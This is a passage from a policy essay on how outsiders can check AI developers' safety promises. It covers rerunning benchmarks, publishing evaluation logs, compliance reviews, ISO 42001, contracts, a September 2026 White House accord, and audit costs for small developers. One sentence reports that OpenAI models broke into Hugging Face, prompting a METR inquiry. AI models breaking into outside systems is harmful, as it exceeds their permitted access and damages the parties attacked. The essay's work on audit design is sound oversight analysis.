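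Scorecards based on public evidence can have the opposite bias. They count missing evidence as failure, which penalises a company that does the work but has nobody to write about it.

Small developers get less attention. The AI Safety Index covers only leading companies, so Magic, Cohere, G42 and Naver don't appear in it. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier check by *MIT Technology Review*, which asked the seven July 2023 signatories what they had done in the year since signing. Only Inflection didn't reply, and by then most of its staff had moved to Microsoft. Cohere and Stability AI had signed later, so the magazine didn't ask them.

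The promise to publish a safety framework allows the fairest comparison between small and large developers, because outsiders can check it equally well at every company. By the end of 2025, four of the ten small or mid-sized Seoul signatories had published one, compared with eight of the ten larger signatories. This suggests that small developers break such promises more often, but the sample is tiny. If size made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 17% of the time. No comparable figures exist for promises about security or internal decisions.

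A buyer should be more suspicious of a pledge outsiders can't check if it comes from a small developer rather than a frontier lab. A small developer has fewer employees who might report a breach, and fewer journalists are looking for one.

### Rerunning tests and publishing the logs

Outsiders can check a published score most directly by repeating the test. Meta's report that Code World Model scored 17.7% on BioLP-Bench is a suitable candidate, because anyone can download the model. A sceptic would take these steps:

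1. Download the weights and compare their cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, with one the developer has published.
2. Obtain the same version of the test.
3. Copy the developer's prompts, grading method, number of attempts and token limit.
4. Run the test and compare the scores.

The scores will rarely match exactly. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, random variation between runs gives the score a standard error of at most

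√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

A score of 18% on 200 questions has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, so two honest runs should differ by less than about 7.5 points 95% of the time. A larger difference needs an explanation, though it may be an innocent one, such as a different prompt. A university group or a careful customer could afford the computing needed to run a question set.

Outsiders can't repeat all of a developer's tests. Some of the best tests are private, and a biologist's red-teaming session doesn't follow a fixed procedure. If the company offers only a hosted model, outsiders also can't test a version trained not to refuse.

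A developer can release its evaluation logs, which record each prompt, the model's answers, its tool use and the final score. The evaluation framework Inspect produces such logs automatically. Readers can use them to check whether refusals, a low token limit or broken tools lowered the score.

Some logs will contain dangerous information, so the developer can give the complete set to an outside reviewer and publish a version without the dangerous answers. If it also publishes a hash of the complete logs on release day, it can't alter them later without the reviewer noticing. Three days of staff time for this work would cost $2,100 at the rate assumed earlier.

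Outsiders can't tell from a run's logs how many other runs the developer discarded. If a model has an even chance of scoring below a threshold on each run, it has a 97% chance of doing so at least once in five runs (1 − 0.5^5). The developer should announce the number of runs before testing starts and then publish every score.

### Keeping old versions of the policy

A public changelog is easier to trust if readers can compare it with the old versions of the policy. The company should give each version a number, a date and a permanent web address, and save a copy with an independent archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which is free.

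Outsiders can save copies of a company's safety framework and compare versions without the company's cooperation. Anyone with a copy of Naver's 2024 framework, for example, can see which promises the 2026 version dropped. Saved copies show only what a company promised and when, so checking what it did requires other evidence.

### Compliance reviews

In a compliance review, an outsider compares a company's conduct with its policy. The reviewer lists every promise in the policy, asks for evidence that the company kept each one, and interviews staff separately. The reviewer then picks a few past releases and follows each from the first test score to the final decision. The reviewer should choose the releases, since the company would offer its best-documented ones.

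For a 50-person company with one or two releases a year, this might take ten days of the reviewer's time and five of the staff's, which would cost $15,500 at the earlier rates. This is separate from the five-day review of test methods in the earlier budget.

An investigation after an incident can cost far more. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of tokens, about 26 times the cost of the routine review. OpenAI, whose models had broken in, paid for the tokens. Few small developers could afford such an inquiry, and many would be reluctant to fund an investigation of their own mistakes.

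Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods used to evaluate them. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to certify that a model is safe. It matters less in a compliance review, because an auditor doesn't need the latest science to see that a company never ran a test it promised.

The reviewer's independence depends heavily on the contract. A small developer should pay the fee before the work starts, let the reviewer publish the conclusions, and limit its own edits to removing dangerous details and trade secrets.

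### What an ISO 42001 certificate leaves out

ISO 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its work on AI. To meet it, a company must have an AI policy, assess risks and impacts, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct problems. An outside certification body first reviews the company's documents, then interviews staff and samples records. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

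If the initial audit takes ten days and preparation takes six weeks of staff time, certification would cost about $33,000 at the earlier rates. The actual cost depends on the company's size and how much of the process it already has in place.

The certificate is useful evidence that the company has a working process and that an outsider has looked at it. But the standard doesn't set a capability threshold or require any particular test of whether a model can help with biological weapons. The company also chooses which activities the certificate covers, so a buyer should check whether it includes model training or only a customer product. The full audit report normally stays private.

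Anthropic received an ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025 and dropped its pledge to pause development thirteen months later. This need not conflict with the standard, because a certified company can change its policy if it follows a proper process. A customer who wants to know whether a developer will stop at a particular danger level therefore needs to read the developer's framework as well as its certificate.

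### Contracts and regulators' requests

A contract can give the customer a right to inspect evidence as well as a right to sue. For example, a bank could require its AI supplier to provide test scores before each update, allow one audit a year and report any serious incident within two days. If the supplier refuses, the bank can end the contract without proving that the model is dangerous. Three days of a lawyer's time to draft standard clauses would cost $3,600 at the outside rate assumed earlier.

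Investors can ask for similar information, and they often have more influence than any single customer. An investment agreement could require the company to send every threshold score to the board and make the next payment depend on a completed compliance review. But investors may prefer a fast release, and they can waive a condition that becomes inconvenient.

Both kinds of contract are usually confidential, so the public may never learn that anyone broke or waived them. A developer can partly solve this by publishing its standard safety clauses and announcing any waiver. A public promise can have legal force even without a contract. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers about their practices, and it has often done so over broken privacy promises. A precise safety pledge would be much easier to enforce this way than one qualified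 with "may" and "as appropriate".

Regulators can demand records that customers would never see, including those on training compute. The EU's AI Office can request them under the powers described earlier, and California can fine large developers that break their own frameworks, though *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A regulator may also keep the records it obtains confidential.

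### The White House accord of September 2026

Six large companies promised to bring in outside auditors when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

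The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The last column uses the same test as the earlier table.

| Deadline | Commitment | Who could check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | An auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Anyone, if the company names the auditor |
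| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | Anyone |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | An auditor |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Nobody, because "aim to" excuses a missed meeting |

The controls are meant to stop models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is narrower than the biological and cyber risks that most safety frameworks cover.

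The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on 31 December and still have no completed audit a year later. A small developer could make a stronger promise for $15,500 by naming its reviewer, setting a date for the report and agreeing to publish the conclusions.

The companies also choose their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and issued Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate, so it would gain if accreditation became a requirement. It is still a good question, because a company that wants a favourable report can choose a lenient auditor.

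### Would compulsory audits favour large companies?

Compulsory audits would be another fixed cost that weighs most heavily on small developers. Suppose a full audit costs $100,000 regardless of the company's size. At the staff rate used earlier, that is about 1.4% of payroll at a 40-person company and 0.01% at a 5,000-person company. A delay would also hurt the small company more, and if good auditors are scarce, they will probably serve Google before a startup.

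Large companies might also influence the audit rules. They would already meet a standard that required a separate risk department or a permanent security team, while a small competitor could fail for lacking one even if its models were safer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

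**Shared auditors.** Small developers could reduce the cost by hiring an auditor together. If preparing the methods costs *F* and applying them to one company costs *v*, each of *n* companies pays

*F* / *n* + *v*.

If an auditor's preparation cost $120,000 and its work for each company cost $12,000, a developer hiring it alone would pay $132,000, while ten developers sharing it would pay $24,000 each. The auditor would also depend less on any one client, but it would have to keep each developer's secrets from the others, and a flaw in its methods would affect all ten. Sharing works best for companies with similar models.

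Some models need less scrutiny than others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels for choosing how thorough an audit should be. Under a system like this, a developer with clearly weak models might only publish its scores and logs and let an outsider repeat one test. A developer that crossed a tripwire would need a compliance review, and one near the frontier would need a full audit of its models and security.

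Banking offers a precedent for outside checks. After the 2008 financial crisis, Ayobami writes, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, replaced the stress-test scenarios that banks had designed themselves with standard ones. The Fed can also decide which banks with assets of $100 billion to $250 billion need stricter treatment. Ayobami proposes similar discretion over AI models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. As with legal duties, the level of scrutiny should depend mainly on what the model can do, not on the company's headcount.

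A government could pay for audits that small companies can't afford. The routine review priced earlier would cost about $1.6 million a year for 100 developers. Public funding would also address auditors' incentive to please whoever pays them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit evaluators, fund them and protect their independence. It argues that AI safety claims rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose.

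California's legislature passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028, as Stan reported in September. Certification would help small developers tell competent auditors from bad ones, but it could also raise fees if few firms qualify.

These measures largely answer the objection about cost. The shortage of skilled auditors is harder to solve, because even with cost-sharing and public money, it takes time to train more people who understand both virology and language models. Until there are more auditors, governments should require full audits only for the most capable models and rely on published scores and logs for the rest.

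A lack of audits can favour large companies too. A hospital choosing between Google and an unknown startup may pick Google because it can't judge the startup's safety claims. A credible review lets the startup support those claims, and the startup may gain more new business from the review than Google would.
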